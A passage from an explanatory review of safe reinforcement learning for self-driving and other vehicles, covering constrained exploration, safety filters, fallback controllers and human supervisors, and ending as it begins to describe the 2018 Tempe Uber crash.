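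Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the vehicle always stays within its limits and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. The proof assumes that disturbances have a known maximum size and that the vehicle starts in a region where it can stay indefinitely and move around safely. The guarantee of a nearly optimal policy also requires accurate knowledge, from the start, of how the vehicle behaves in that region.

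The guarantee also becomes expensive as the situation gets more complicated. For a common type of Gaussian process, the worst-case number of measurements grows roughly as

(1/ε²) · (ln 1/ε)²ⁿ

where ε is the error that the designers will tolerate and n is the number of values that describe the state. With ε at 0.1 and all constants ignored, this gives about 79,000 measurements for a car described by four values. If the state also includes two other road users with four values each, the figure is about 49 billion. A better algorithm might need far fewer, since the paper's lower bound has n/2 in the exponent instead of 2n, but that bound still grows exponentially with n.

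The experiments simulated a car and a drone. The car had to follow a path on a track, and four values described its position, direction and speed. Prajapat and colleagues compared a car using SageDynX with one that learned nothing new and one that explored for 1,000 steps before trying to follow the path well. SageDynX's total shortfall against a car with perfect knowledge was about a tenth of theirs. It computed each set of controls in about 32 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor, which is fast enough for real driving. However, the task was to stay on the track and did not involve predicting other drivers.

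### Falling back on a cautious policy

For a complicated task, it may be easier to train a cautious policy than to specify a safe region. Developers can produce one from recordings or in a simulator. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, built an algorithm called SOOPER around this idea. A bolder policy controls the vehicle as long as

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost < d

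The estimate assumes that the car takes the bold policy's next action and then follows the cautious policy for the rest of the run. Suppose the budget is 10 points and the car has used 4. If the next action followed by cautious driving could add another 5, the bold policy keeps control. If it could add 7, the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes a margin for uncertainty, so the cautious policy takes over earlier in unfamiliar situations. As the car collects data, the margin shrinks and the bold policy can drive for longer.

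The bold policy trains inside a model of the world that SOOPER learns from these runs. Each imagined run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and its final reward is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would still earn. The bold policy therefore improves its score by finding better ways to drive that don't trigger a takeover. Wendl and colleagues write on their project page that the policies known to be safe at first are unlikely to include the best one, so SOOPER adds a bonus for visiting states where its model is uncertain. This expands the set of safe policies while the car works on its task.

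With high probability, the expected cost provably stays within d in every episode of learning. This improves on the Lagrangian method, which may exceed the limit during training, but the guarantee still covers only the average cost.

The proof also makes the strong assumption that the cautious policy is at least as safe as the best policy from every state, including states it would never have entered by itself. For example, a policy that has always waited for long gaps may react badly if it takes over halfway through a short one.

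SOOPER was the only method tested that stayed within the cost limit on all five simulated tasks where the physics differed from what the cautious policy had trained on. It also worked in a simulated balancing task with only small greyscale images as input.

Wendl and colleagues then trained the algorithm on a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, it earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. This is good evidence that a learner can improve on a physical vehicle without exceeding its safety limit. But a motion-capture system tracked the car's position, and the obstacles were tyres rather than people. The software also estimated its uncertainty from how much the predictions of several neural networks differed. This worked well in the tests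 but does not by itself guarantee the accurate bounds that the proof requires. Wendl and colleagues list enforcing limits on particular states and learning without resets as unsolved problems.

### Learning about crashes in a simulator

Other road users are harder to model than a car's handling, and a learner may need to see many failures before it can predict them. In driving research, these failures usually happen in a simulator.

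Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, gave a driving policy a forecast of how many steps remain before the next violation as an extra input. A second network learns the forecast from the policy's own runs. The policy can then drive cautiously when a violation is near and more freely otherwise. This is meant to keep it from becoming too cautious after early failures, a known weakness of constrained learners.

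They added the forecast to five existing constrained algorithms, including CPO and a Lagrangian method. They trained each algorithm in the MetaDrive simulator on 5,000 scenes recorded by Waymo or 5,000 from nuPlan, another driving dataset. The simulator replayed the scenes with traffic that reacted to the car. The table gives the average cost over 1,000 test scenes, with and without the forecast.

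| Algorithm | Cost on Waymo scenes | Cost on nuPlan scenes |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

The forecast reduced the cost for four algorithms on the Waymo scenes and three on nuPlan, but it more than doubled the cost for the other two on nuPlan. It also raised the rate at which TRPO-PID reached the destination on the Waymo scenes from 67% to 92%, but lowered OnCRPO's rate on nuPlan from 92% to 74%. A developer could not assume that adding such a forecast would make a given system safer.

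The costs were also high in absolute terms. Every collision or departure from the road adds 2 points, so even the lowest average, 1.15, corresponds to more than one counted violation for every two scenes. The scenes were short, with tracks averaging about 130 metres in the Waymo set and 90 metres in the nuPlan set. The expert reference scored 0.16 and 0.07. The cost function gives hitting a pedestrian the same weight as driving off the road, so a lower cost need not mean fewer injuries. The forecasting network learns from violations that the learner itself commits, so this training method is suitable only for a simulator.

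In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this by having other drivers make the mistakes. Their system plans with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop if the car takes a given series of actions. The planner chooses the series with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to favour actions whose results the model overestimates. Overestimates are most likely for actions that are rare in the training data, and recordings of good driving contain few mistakes. Qu and colleagues say that correcting the overestimates requires experience of failure, which developers cannot gather on public roads.

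SAFER therefore stages failures in simulation. Partly trained driving programs and scripted disturbances put the car in dangerous situations, and the simulation continues until the consequences are clear. At every step, an expert program records what it would have done and how promising the situation is. The world model learns what mistakes lead to, and the policy learns how to recover from them. When SAFER drives, its planner scores each possible manoeuvre by predicted reward minus a penalty for collision risk. SAFER then uses its own driving to update its predictions of movement, reward and collision risk, but leaves unchanged the parts it could learn only from the expert program.

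In the CARLA simulator, SAFER had a route completion of 0.95, the highest of the methods compared. It also earned the highest reward in MetaDrive, 53.4 in ordinary traffic and 49.0 in traffic designed to be dangerous. Qu and colleagues report that updating the predictions of reward and risk, as well as those of movement, made every type of collision rarer. This result supports preparing a system with staged failures before it learns from its own driving.

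All of these results come from simulation, and in CARLA the system received a bird's-eye view directly from the simulator, so it did not have to interpret sensor data. The collision penalty is also capped, so a large enough predicted reward could outweigh it. Qu and colleagues trained the risk predictor so that braking harder does not raise the predicted risk of a collision. This is usually reasonable, but it could be wrong when another vehicle is following closely.

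### A heat pump on a test bench

The clearest example of a safe learner on a full-size vehicle comes from a much simpler task than driving. *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025) describes a method for tuning the heat pump that cools the cabin of an electric car. The learner chooses how far the refrigerant should cool below its condensation temperature. One setting is most efficient, but if the setting is too high, the refrigerant pressure exceeds its safe limit.

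The learner starts at 15 degrees, a setting known to be safe, and tries one slightly higher and one slightly lower to find out which direction raises the pressure. It then uses a Gaussian process to estimate the efficiency of other settings and tries those where the estimate is uncertain and a better result is possible. As the pressure approaches the limit, a barrier function reduces the size of its steps.

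In simulation, the method found a nearly optimal setting in 18 experiments, or about an hour and a half, without exceeding the pressure limit. Random exploration took 25 experiments, and a method that always tried the most uncertain setting took 22. Both exceeded the limit, as expected, because they could choose any setting from 3 to 40 degrees and everything from 25 degrees up was unsafe. Caution did not slow the first method down, because avoiding the dangerous settings left it fewer to test.

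The team then ran the method on a real car in a climate chamber. *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system* (2026) gives results for three combinations of weather and pressure limit. The learner needed seven or eight experiments for each combination, came within 2% of the best possible efficiency and never exceeded the pressure limit. When the engineers raised the limit in one test, the learner explored up to 18.7 degrees, well below the 25.3 degrees at which the pressure would have reached the new limit.

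The new method mainly saved engineering time. It reduced total calibration time by 69%, but the car's conventional settings were also within 2% of the best efficiency. The learner handled only one of the three safety limits, and the car's existing software enforced the other two.

A heat pump suits this kind of learning unusually well. The learner adjusts one setting, a sensor measures the pressure, and the method can assume that the pressure changes steadily in one direction as the setting rises. Each experiment takes about five minutes, and a bad one might damage a compressor. A self-driving car making a left turn has seconds to act, other people respond to what it does, and a bad experiment can kill someone. Even for the heat pump, Garg and colleagues have so far tested learning only on the bench and leave learning on the road to future work.

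## Filters that override unsafe actions

A safety filter is a separate check between the learner and the car's controls. The policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the result, and the car carries out either that action or a safer replacement. The filter is meant to block violations from the first day, whereas a learner trained with a limit on violations has to commit some before it can learn to avoid them. Developers can leave the filter unchanged while the policy changes, so a proof about the filter remains valid after each update.

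### Braking in time

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) towards a stationary lorry. Its designers allow 0.5 seconds for the system to react and assume that the brakes can slow the car by 6 m/s². To stop, the car needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

The filter has to brake before the gap falls below this distance. If it checks proposals ten times a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between checks. At a gap of 30 metres, the policy may try holding its speed, because 28.5 metres will remain at the next check. At 27 metres, holding its speed would leave only 25.5 metres, so the filter brakes instead.

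If the lorry is moving, it also needs some distance to stop, so the car can follow more closely. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, calculate the safe distance as

d = v² / 2a − v_L² / 2a_L + δv

where v and a are the car's speed and braking rate, v_L and a_L are those of the vehicle ahead, and δ is the reaction time. For a lorry moving at 10 m/s with equally good brakes, d is 17.9 metres.

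*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when to intervene. Here the monitor compares the gap with the stopping distance, the fallback is full braking, and the rule is a threshold. Real traffic needs more elaborate versions of all three.

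### Shields built from a formal rule

To build a shield, designers write a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually be true. For the left turn, the rule might be that the car must never be in the junction when an oncoming vehicle arrives. The designers also supply a simplified, finite-state model of the road.

Software then treats driving as a game between the car and its surroundings. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the surroundings could force the car into a marked one. It repeats the second step until it finds no more, which also marks states where it is already too late to avoid breaking the rule, such as being 20 metres from the lorry at 15 m/s. The shield forbids any action that could lead to a marked state. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026)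 credits this construction to Alshiekh and colleagues.

A probabilistic shield allows some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state and hides actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold from the learner. In a small grid world with lava, learners with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and committed only a few violations. A learner without a shield also eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava during training.

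The number of states grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. If four values describe each vehicle and each value has ten levels, three vehicles give 10¹² states. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out that most methods also assume complete knowledge of the part of the environment that matters for safety.

In *Towards safe reinforcement learning-based traffic control via safety-layer action correction*, Liu and Mihaylova (2026) applied a shield-like filter to automated vehicles in mixed traffic. They trained the vehicles with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in the traffic simulator SUMO. The filtered learner violated no constraints, and its training performance was competitive with that of a baseline that was only penalized for violations. Violations are easier to avoid in SUMO than on a street because simulated drivers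 follow known rules.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function works with continuous positions and speeds, so it needs no list of states. It is a function h of the state x, and the safe set contains every state where

h(x) ≥ 0

In the braking example, h is the gap minus the stopping distance. The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −k · h(x)

where k is a positive constant. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all at zero. If the model of the car is correct, a car that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal:

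minimize ½ ‖a − a_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −k · h(x)

The action must also be physically possible for the car. With k at 0.5 per second, a car that proposes to hold its speed of 15 m/s behind the stationary lorry would get these corrections:

| Gap | Margin h | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 33.75 m | Leaves the action alone |
| 46.25 m | 20 m | Brakes at 1.7 m/s² |
| 36.25 m | 10 m | Brakes at 3.3 m/s² |
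| 26.25 m | 0 m | Brakes at 5.0 m/s² |

The car starts braking gently at about 56 metres instead of braking hard at 27. Doubling k would delay the first correction to about 41 metres.

Finding a suitable h is harder when the car has to satisfy many constraints at once, because sometimes no action meets them all. Cao and colleagues found that the optimization in their barrier-function baseline often had no solution near the edge of the safe set, though they add that more tuning might have helped.

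*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem with a filter that predicts, several steps ahead, the path that would follow from the policy's proposal. At every predicted step, h must be at least a fixed fraction ρ of its previous value, and the path must end where a backup controller could keep the vehicle safe. If the proposal would take the vehicle too close to an obstacle, the filter searches for a path around it.

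Their learning method, SOAR-Flow, starts with a policy trained on recordings and improves it by trial and error behind this filter. They tested it in the MetaDrive simulator on 20 road layouts that were not in the recordings. Each run lasted a million steps.

| Method | Runs completed safely with the filter off | Safety cost during filtered training | Actions corrected with the filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
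| Recordings only | 70% | – | 3.33% |
| Flow-Q-only | 42% | 18.22 | 37.11% |
| Cal-QL | 88% | 6.94 | 5.25% |
| PROTO-SAC | 91.6% | 4.66 | 3.86% |
| Gaussian-DSAC | 96% | 0.85 | 2.68% |
| SOAR-Flow | 100% | 0.18 | 0.72% |

Flow-Q-only became worse than the policy it started from, which shows that a filter does not ensure a learner improves. SOAR-Flow's training cost was low but not zero, so some violations occurred even with the filter on.

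Li and colleagues also trained a physical uncrewed vehicle on obstacle courses, starting from 24 human demonstrations. With the filter off but the path-tracking controller still on, the trained policy completed all 20 test runs on each of the two training courses. It completed 19 of 20 on a corner not used in training, compared with 18 for Gaussian-DSAC. The safety controller alone completed 17 of 20, and in one run it hit the second obstacle. Twenty runs are too few to tell which learner is better, but the collision shows that the controller behind the guarantee can fail.

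### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates every position a vehicle could reach, given limits on its movement. Wang and Althoff's filter uses it to check a two-second plan:

1. It predicts every area that other vehicles could occupy during those two seconds, assuming that they obey physical limits and traffic rules.
2. It finds states at the end of the plan from which the car could stay safe indefinitely. In these states, the car has enough distance to the vehicles ahead and behind.
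3. It calculates where the car itself could go without entering an area that another vehicle might occupy.
4. It changes the learner's plan as little as possible so that the car stays in this free space and ends in a safe state.

If no such plan exists, the car continues with its last verified plan. When that plan runs out, an emergency program brakes fully if the danger is ahead or accelerates fully if it is behind.

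The filter was tested on 2,816 scenes made from drone recordings of German motorways. During the first third of training, the learner without a filter almost always crashed or left the road. The filtered learner never caused a collision or left the road, and it learned much faster.

The filter took an average of 473 milliseconds to run, although the car was supposed to make a new plan every 400 milliseconds. Wang and Althoff say the filter would run faster if its code were written for speed rather than for quick prototyping. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff use a filter to verify high-level actions, such as changing lanes or crossing an intersection, before the car performs them.

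### A simple fallback controller

Another approach is to switch from the learner to a simple, trusted controller when the system gets close to danger. In the Simplex architecture, engineers design this fallback controller in advance and calculate the region in which it can keep the system safe. The learner acts inside this region, and the fallback takes over near its edge. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three related methods, compares them by the states in which they leave the learner's actions unchanged.

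Evans, Betz and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* to train a real car one-tenth the size of a Formula 1 car. They divided the track map into small squares and the car's direction into 41 angles, then identified the combinations of square and angle from which the car could always continue without hitting the boundary. Ten times a second, a supervisory program checked whether the learner's steering would keep the car in one of these safe combinations. If not, a standard path-following program steered the car back towards the centre of the track.

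The learner started with random steering, and its only reward was a penalty of 1 for each intervention. It drove two laps at 2 m/s, making about 800 decisions and pausing after every 20 to update its policy. Training took around ten minutes, and the car never crashed. Evans and colleagues then removed the supervisor and compared the policy with one trained for 30,000 steps in simulation. The policy trained on the car took 32.5 seconds per lap, while the one trained in simulation took 35.5. On a track new to both, they took 10.1 and 12.8 seconds respectively.

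This is direct evidence that a physical vehicle can learn from scratch without crashing. But the track was fixed and fully mapped, nothing else moved on it, and the learner controlled only the steering. The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of learning on a real car, because the baseline had a different reward and the supervisor-trained policy beat it in simulated laps too.

Switching suddenly between learner and fallback can make learning unstable, so Cao and colleagues designed AutoSafe to blend their actions:

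executed action = (1 − λ) · learner's action + λ · fallback action

The weight λ is near 0 when the system is well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its edge. AutoSafe learns how sharply λ should rise. The blend also reduces the random variation in the learner's actions, so the learner explores less near danger.

The table shows average results from two simulated robots.

| Method | Quadrotor reward | Quadrotor violations | Four-legged robot reward | Four-legged robot violations |
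|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.6 | 2,437 | 602 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian penalty | 0.0 | 262,756 | 18 | 17,825 |
| Barrier function | 132 | 877 | 13 | 17,502 |
| Sudden switch to fallback | 17.5 | 50 | 1,881 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 741 | 0 | 2,015 | 0 |

AutoSafe had a large advantage on the quadrotor, but on the four-legged robot its reward varied too much between runs to show a clear improvement over sudden switching. Neither method had any violations when balancing a pole on a cart or regulating blood glucose, and sudden switching earned slightly more reward on the glucose task. The physical test used a cart and pole, not a car.

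A blend of two physically possible actions is always physically possible, as Cao and colleagues note, but it may not be safe in traffic. If the learner steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the average may go straight into it. AutoSafe switches completely to the fallback when its monitor detects an imminent violation, so a good monitor could prevent such a collision. Cao and colleagues say that moving obstacles may require further changes to the filter.

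### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo also separates planning from checking, although its cars run frozen models and do not explore. In its December 2025 account, Waymo describes an onboard validation layer that verifies the paths produced by its generative driving model. Waymo adds in its August 2026 account that this layer is independent and checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. It calls the layer a "hard backstop" for plans that break a limit or risk a collision.

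Waymo considers a layer that overrides unsafe actions essential for driverless operation. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end model, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands, is risky because even the best AI models still hallucinate.

Unlike the filters above, Waymo's layer is based on AI and uses techniques from reinforcement learning. This may help it assess situations too complicated for a hand-written formula, but developers then also have to test the layer for learned mistakes. Waymo's August account does not include how often the layer rejects plans, or any crash figures for the same cars without it. The company's low rate of serious crashes therefore reflects the whole system and does not show how much the layer contributes.

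### Wrong assumptions about the world

A filter is only as reliable as the information it receives. If the sensors in the braking example overestimate the gap by 3 metres, the filter brakes too late and the car hits the lorry at 6 m/s (13 mph). If they miss the lorry altogether, the filter does not brake. A separate checker does not prevent these failures if it uses the same faulty data as the planner.

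Designers can add a margin for small errors. Wang and Althoff allow for 0.1 metres of error in the car's starting position and 0.1 m/s in its speed. Designers need independent sensors, or a different way of interpreting sensor data, to catch objects the car misses. The car can allow for objects hidden around a corner by driving slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see.

The filter's model of the car may also be wrong. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 35.6 metres to stop. If it still relies on the dry-road figure of 26.25 metres, it hits the lorry at 8.7 m/s (19 mph). Wang and Althoff recommend checking that the model covers all the behaviour recorded from the real vehicle. The filter can also learn the model's error during operation and adjust for it, but this makes the filter a learning system too.

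Small errors can also accumulate. Li and colleagues prove that if the margin falls below its required value by at most ε at each step, then after t steps

h(xₜ) ≥ ρᵗ · h(x₀) − ε · (1 − ρᵗ) / (1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.9 and ε is 10 centimetres, the guaranteed margin eventually falls to minus 1 metre, so a designer would need to add a metre to the safe distance. The proof also assumes that the filter can always find an acceptable action. It covers only the moments when the filter checks the vehicle, whereas Wang and Althoff's method also covers the time between checks.

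The hardest assumptions are about other people. Wang and Althoff guarantee "legal safety", meaning the car will not cause a collision if everyone else follows the traffic rules. When they gave the filter random actions to correct, 11.5% of runs ended in a collision caused by another vehicle. Excluding runs that started in a position the filter could not handle, the rate was about one in seven. Random driving is an extreme test, and the other vehicles were replayed from recordings, so they could not react to the car. Even so, the result shows that people can still be hurt in collisions the car did not cause.

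Wang and Althoff's filter drops an assumption about another vehicle once it detects a violation, then relies on the emergency program if necessary. A stricter filter could assume the worst from the start, but designers would still have to choose the right worst case. Wang and Althoff tested an earlier barrier-function method that assumed the vehicles ahead might brake as hard as possible. The method did not account for a driver changing lanes, and its rate of unsafe outcomes rose as the planning period grew from 0.04 to 4 seconds.

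### Filters that are too strict

Pessimistic assumptions can stop a car from driving normally. In the earlier left-turn example, the car needed 3.6 seconds to clear the junction, so a six-second gap left 2.4 seconds to spare. If the filter assumes that the oncoming driver, now at 15 m/s, might accelerate at 3 m/s², the gap could shrink to 4.2 seconds. That would leave 0.6 seconds, less than the one second the designers required. The filter would block a turn the car had always made safely, and in steady traffic the car might never turn.

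Cao and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying a setting that controls how early the filter intervenes, from 0 (as late as possible) to 1 (the fallback is always in control). At 0, AutoSafe earned a reward of 498 on the quadrotor and averaged one violation. At 0.5 it earned 741 with no violations, and at 1 it also had no violations but earned only 9.9. The absence of violations in AutoSafe's main results therefore depended on a well-chosen setting.

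A strict filter can also prevent learning. When the fallback takes over, the car does the same thing whatever the learner proposed, so the learner finds out little about which proposal would have been better. In one of Cao and colleagues' cart-and-pole tests, the fallback was designed to keep the cart at one position, while the learner had to move it 10 or 20 centimetres away. With sudden switching, the number of interventions fell at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. AutoSafe continued to improve because its blended action still depended partly on the learner's proposal.

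Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not reduce the performance a learner eventually reaches. Their "perfect" filter intervenes only when an action would take the system outside the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The learning algorithm can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that braking is what happens when it presses the accelerator too close to a lorry. A standard algorithm that would converge without the filter therefore also converges with it, and the best filtered policy does as well as the best safe policy. In tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, they observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of learners without a filter.

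This theorem is compatible with the learning problems that Cao and colleagues found, because it concerns the final policy, not how quickly or smoothly a neural network learns it. The theorem also holds only if the filter is perfect and the environment's rules do not change. On public roads, nobody can calculate the largest safe set exactly, because it depends on what other people might do. Oh and colleagues advise using the most permissive safe filter available for both training and deployment.

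### Learners that depend on corrections

A system that trains with a safety filter can come to rely on it. If the filter always brakes in time, for example, a car may never learn to brake by itself. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig say in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) that this is not a problem if the filter always stays on. But this reliance makes the filter a single point of failure, and frequent corrections can make the ride rough.

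Adding the filter only after training causes a different problem. The policy has never experienced the filter, so it may keep proposing actions that the filter blocks. The car then accelerates, brakes and accelerates again, a pattern that engineers call *chattering*. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend three changes to training, which they tested on a small drone:

- Run the filter during training, so that the policy learns how the filtered system behaves.
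- Subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the square of each correction.
- Start each training run only from states where the filter can find a safe action.

The changes reduced chattering, eliminated violations during training and improved the final performance. However, the penalty needs careful tuning and does not guarantee that the policy will eventually propose only safe actions.

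Researchers disagree about whether the policy must be penalized for overrides during training. Oh and colleagues' theorem does not require a penalty, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes training competing robots behind filters without adding one. Omitting the penalty makes sense if the filter will always be there. A penalty is more useful if corrections are uncomfortable for passengers or if the policy may have to operate after the filter fails.

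SOAR-Flow also trains the policy to imitate the filter's corrections and to predict when it will need more of them, so the car can slow down earlier instead of waiting for the filter to brake. In simulation, the filter corrected 0.72% of actions, compared with 4.98% without the imitation and 1.98% without the prediction. On one of the physical courses, the filter still corrected 0.68% of actions, or about one every 15 seconds at ten proposals a second. Yet the same policy completed all 20 runs there with the filter off, so most corrections probably did not prevent a crash.

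A developer cannot conclude that a filter is safe to remove just because it rarely intervenes. In Evans and colleagues' simulated tests, the filter rarely had to intervene by the end of training. But when they removed it on a model of the Monaco circuit, the learned policy crashed on about one lap in twenty.

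## Human supervisors during learning and testing

A safety filter stops only the dangers that its designers knew how to model. A person in the driver's seat can recognize many others, such as a child about to run after a ball. Developers therefore rely on people to catch the mistakes of systems that are still learning or under test. These supervisors may be professional safety drivers, experts whose corrections become training data, or owners supervising driver assistance. They can stay attentive most easily early in training, when the system makes mistakes constantly, but tend to stop watching for mistakes once they become rare.

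### Fifteen minutes on a private road

In 2018, researchers at the British start-up Wayve let a real car learn to follow a lane by trial and error. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks) on a full-sized autonomous car. The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one camera and an onboard computer, practised on 250 metres of private road at no more than 10 km/h.

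The policy started with random parameters, and the software added random noise to its steering and speed, so the car did explore. The reward was the car's forward speed, and an attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so the best policy was the one that went furthest without an intervention. After each attempt, the driver returned the car to the centre of the lane while the computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy. If the driver had taken over for a reason unrelated to the car's driving, such as another motorist wanting to use the road, the team could cancel the attempt so that the car learned nothing from it.

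| Policy | Attempts in training | Training time | Interventions on the test drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from raw camera images | 35 | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 15 minutes | 0 |

The researchers had already tuned the algorithm's settings in a simulator, so these times leave out some of the work.

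Low speed made the driver's job manageable. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car stops within 5 metres from 10 km/h but needs 64 metres from 45 mph. The team also had to choose noise the driver could anticipate. The car would have learned more from larger, longer swerves, but it would have been harder to supervise.

Kendall and colleagues point out that when interventions are the learning signal, a car learns less from each hour of driving as it improves, because interventions become rarer. Rewarding a car for the distance it drives between interventions could also encourage it to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across traffic.

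### Software that asks for help

Wayve's safety driver had to notice every mistake. SAGE, the software by Hu and colleagues described earlier, does part of this job itself:

1. Several neural networks predict what will happen over the next few steps if the car follows its current policy. Their predictions include the probability ĉ of a collision or traffic violation.
2. SAGE combines this probability with a measure of the networks' uncertainty, σ̂, to get a risk signal: F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂. The weight β is between 0 and 1.
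3. It compares its earlier predictions with what actually happened. Large errors mean that the situation is unfamiliar, so it lowers the threshold for asking for help: τ = τ_max − ρ(τ_max − τ_min). Here ρ rises with unfamiliarity.
4. If F exceeds τ, an expert takes control and keeps it for a short time, which prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.
5. The policy trains on the takeover. It imitates the expert most strongly where the expert's action appears much better than its own. A separate penalty, adjusted during training as in the Lagrangian method, discourages it from entering situations with a high F.

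Suppose β is 0.5, the predicted chance of a violation is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.5, so F is 0.4. The threshold can vary between 0.3 and 0.6. On a familiar street with ρ at 0.1, the threshold is 0.57, and the car keeps control because F is below it. On an unfamiliar street with ρ at 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.36, so the expert takes over.

The uncertainty measure may be the weakest part of this design. SAGE averages the spread of outcomes that each network predicts. This mainly measures predicted randomness in the environment, and a network can predict a narrow spread even in a situation that was absent from its training data. Disagreement between the networks' predictions would be a more direct sign that they haven't learned enough about a situation.

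Hu and colleagues trained SAGE on 400 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on another 100. They also made a second, more dangerous version of each scene by changing how other vehicles behaved, for example by having them cut in suddenly.

| Method | Collisions in normal scenes | Collisions in dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard learning algorithm | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL, an earlier method that predicts risk | 12.4% | 29.0% |
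| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

SAGE clearly improved on the alternatives, but it still had a collision in one of every 11 short scenes, which is far too often for a real road.

The experts in the driving simulations were programs, which could take over without the delay of a human takeover. In one test, the learner drove one route 1,000 times and then switched to a new one. Its risk signal and the number of takeovers rose at first, then fell as it adapted. However, the expert program had already trained on the second route. A car that meets a new hazard in traffic may have no such expert.

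The physical tests used a small mobile robot that drove around obstacles indoors at about 0.4 metres per second. It reached its goal in all 80 runs, compared with 70 for the next-best learning method. It also improved on its expert. The expert usually stopped abruptly when a moving obstacle cut across the robot's path, but after several rounds of training the robot learned to pass behind the obstacle.

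Hu and colleagues warn that the risk signal may be inaccurate when sensors degrade or a situation is highly unusual, so the request for help could come too late. The theoretical guarantees for learners that ask a mentor also depend on the learner recognizing unfamiliar situations.

### Learning among pedestrians

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among real pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Their method, H-DSAC, needs no reward function. Whenever the human driver overrides the policy, the software gives the driver's action a value of +1 and the policy's proposed action a value of −1. It then spreads these values back to the moments leading up to the takeover. The policy therefore learns to avoid both the rejected actions and situations in which a person is likely to intervene.

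H-DSAC was first compared with other methods in the MetaDrive simulator. A person controlled the car for about 30% of its 50,000 training steps, and the car had about 32 collisions. SAC, which had no human help, had about 7,900 collisions in a million steps, or 12 times as many per step. After training, H-DSAC completed 83% of its test runs, compared with 73% for SAC and 97% for the human demonstrations.

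On the campus, the vehicle began with an untrained policy and drove almost at random for the first 10,000 steps, so the driver took over often. Takeovers became less frequent until about step 50,000, when the team introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. Takeovers then rose sharply before falling again. By step 80,000, the vehicle could complete the route without help. It also drove a second route it had not trained on, which included a busy junction.

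This experiment comes closest, of those described so far, to in-vehicle online learning among ordinary road users. It shows that a driver can supervise such a vehicle through a short course of training. But training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, or a little under three hours, and only the last half hour came after the policy had become stable. Li and colleagues do not report the number of near misses on the campus. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the driver would still be alert after hundreds of hours with a car that rarely made mistakes.

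A supervisor would have to be very reliable to make a car that explores at random as safe as ordinary traffic. The invented car in the earlier example crashed once every 8,300 miles. If a supervisor prevented 90% of those crashes, the car would crash once every 83,000 miles. US vehicles as a whole have one police-reported crash every 301,000 miles, and to match that rate the supervisor would have to prevent about 97% of the car's crashes.

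### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself with one operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat.

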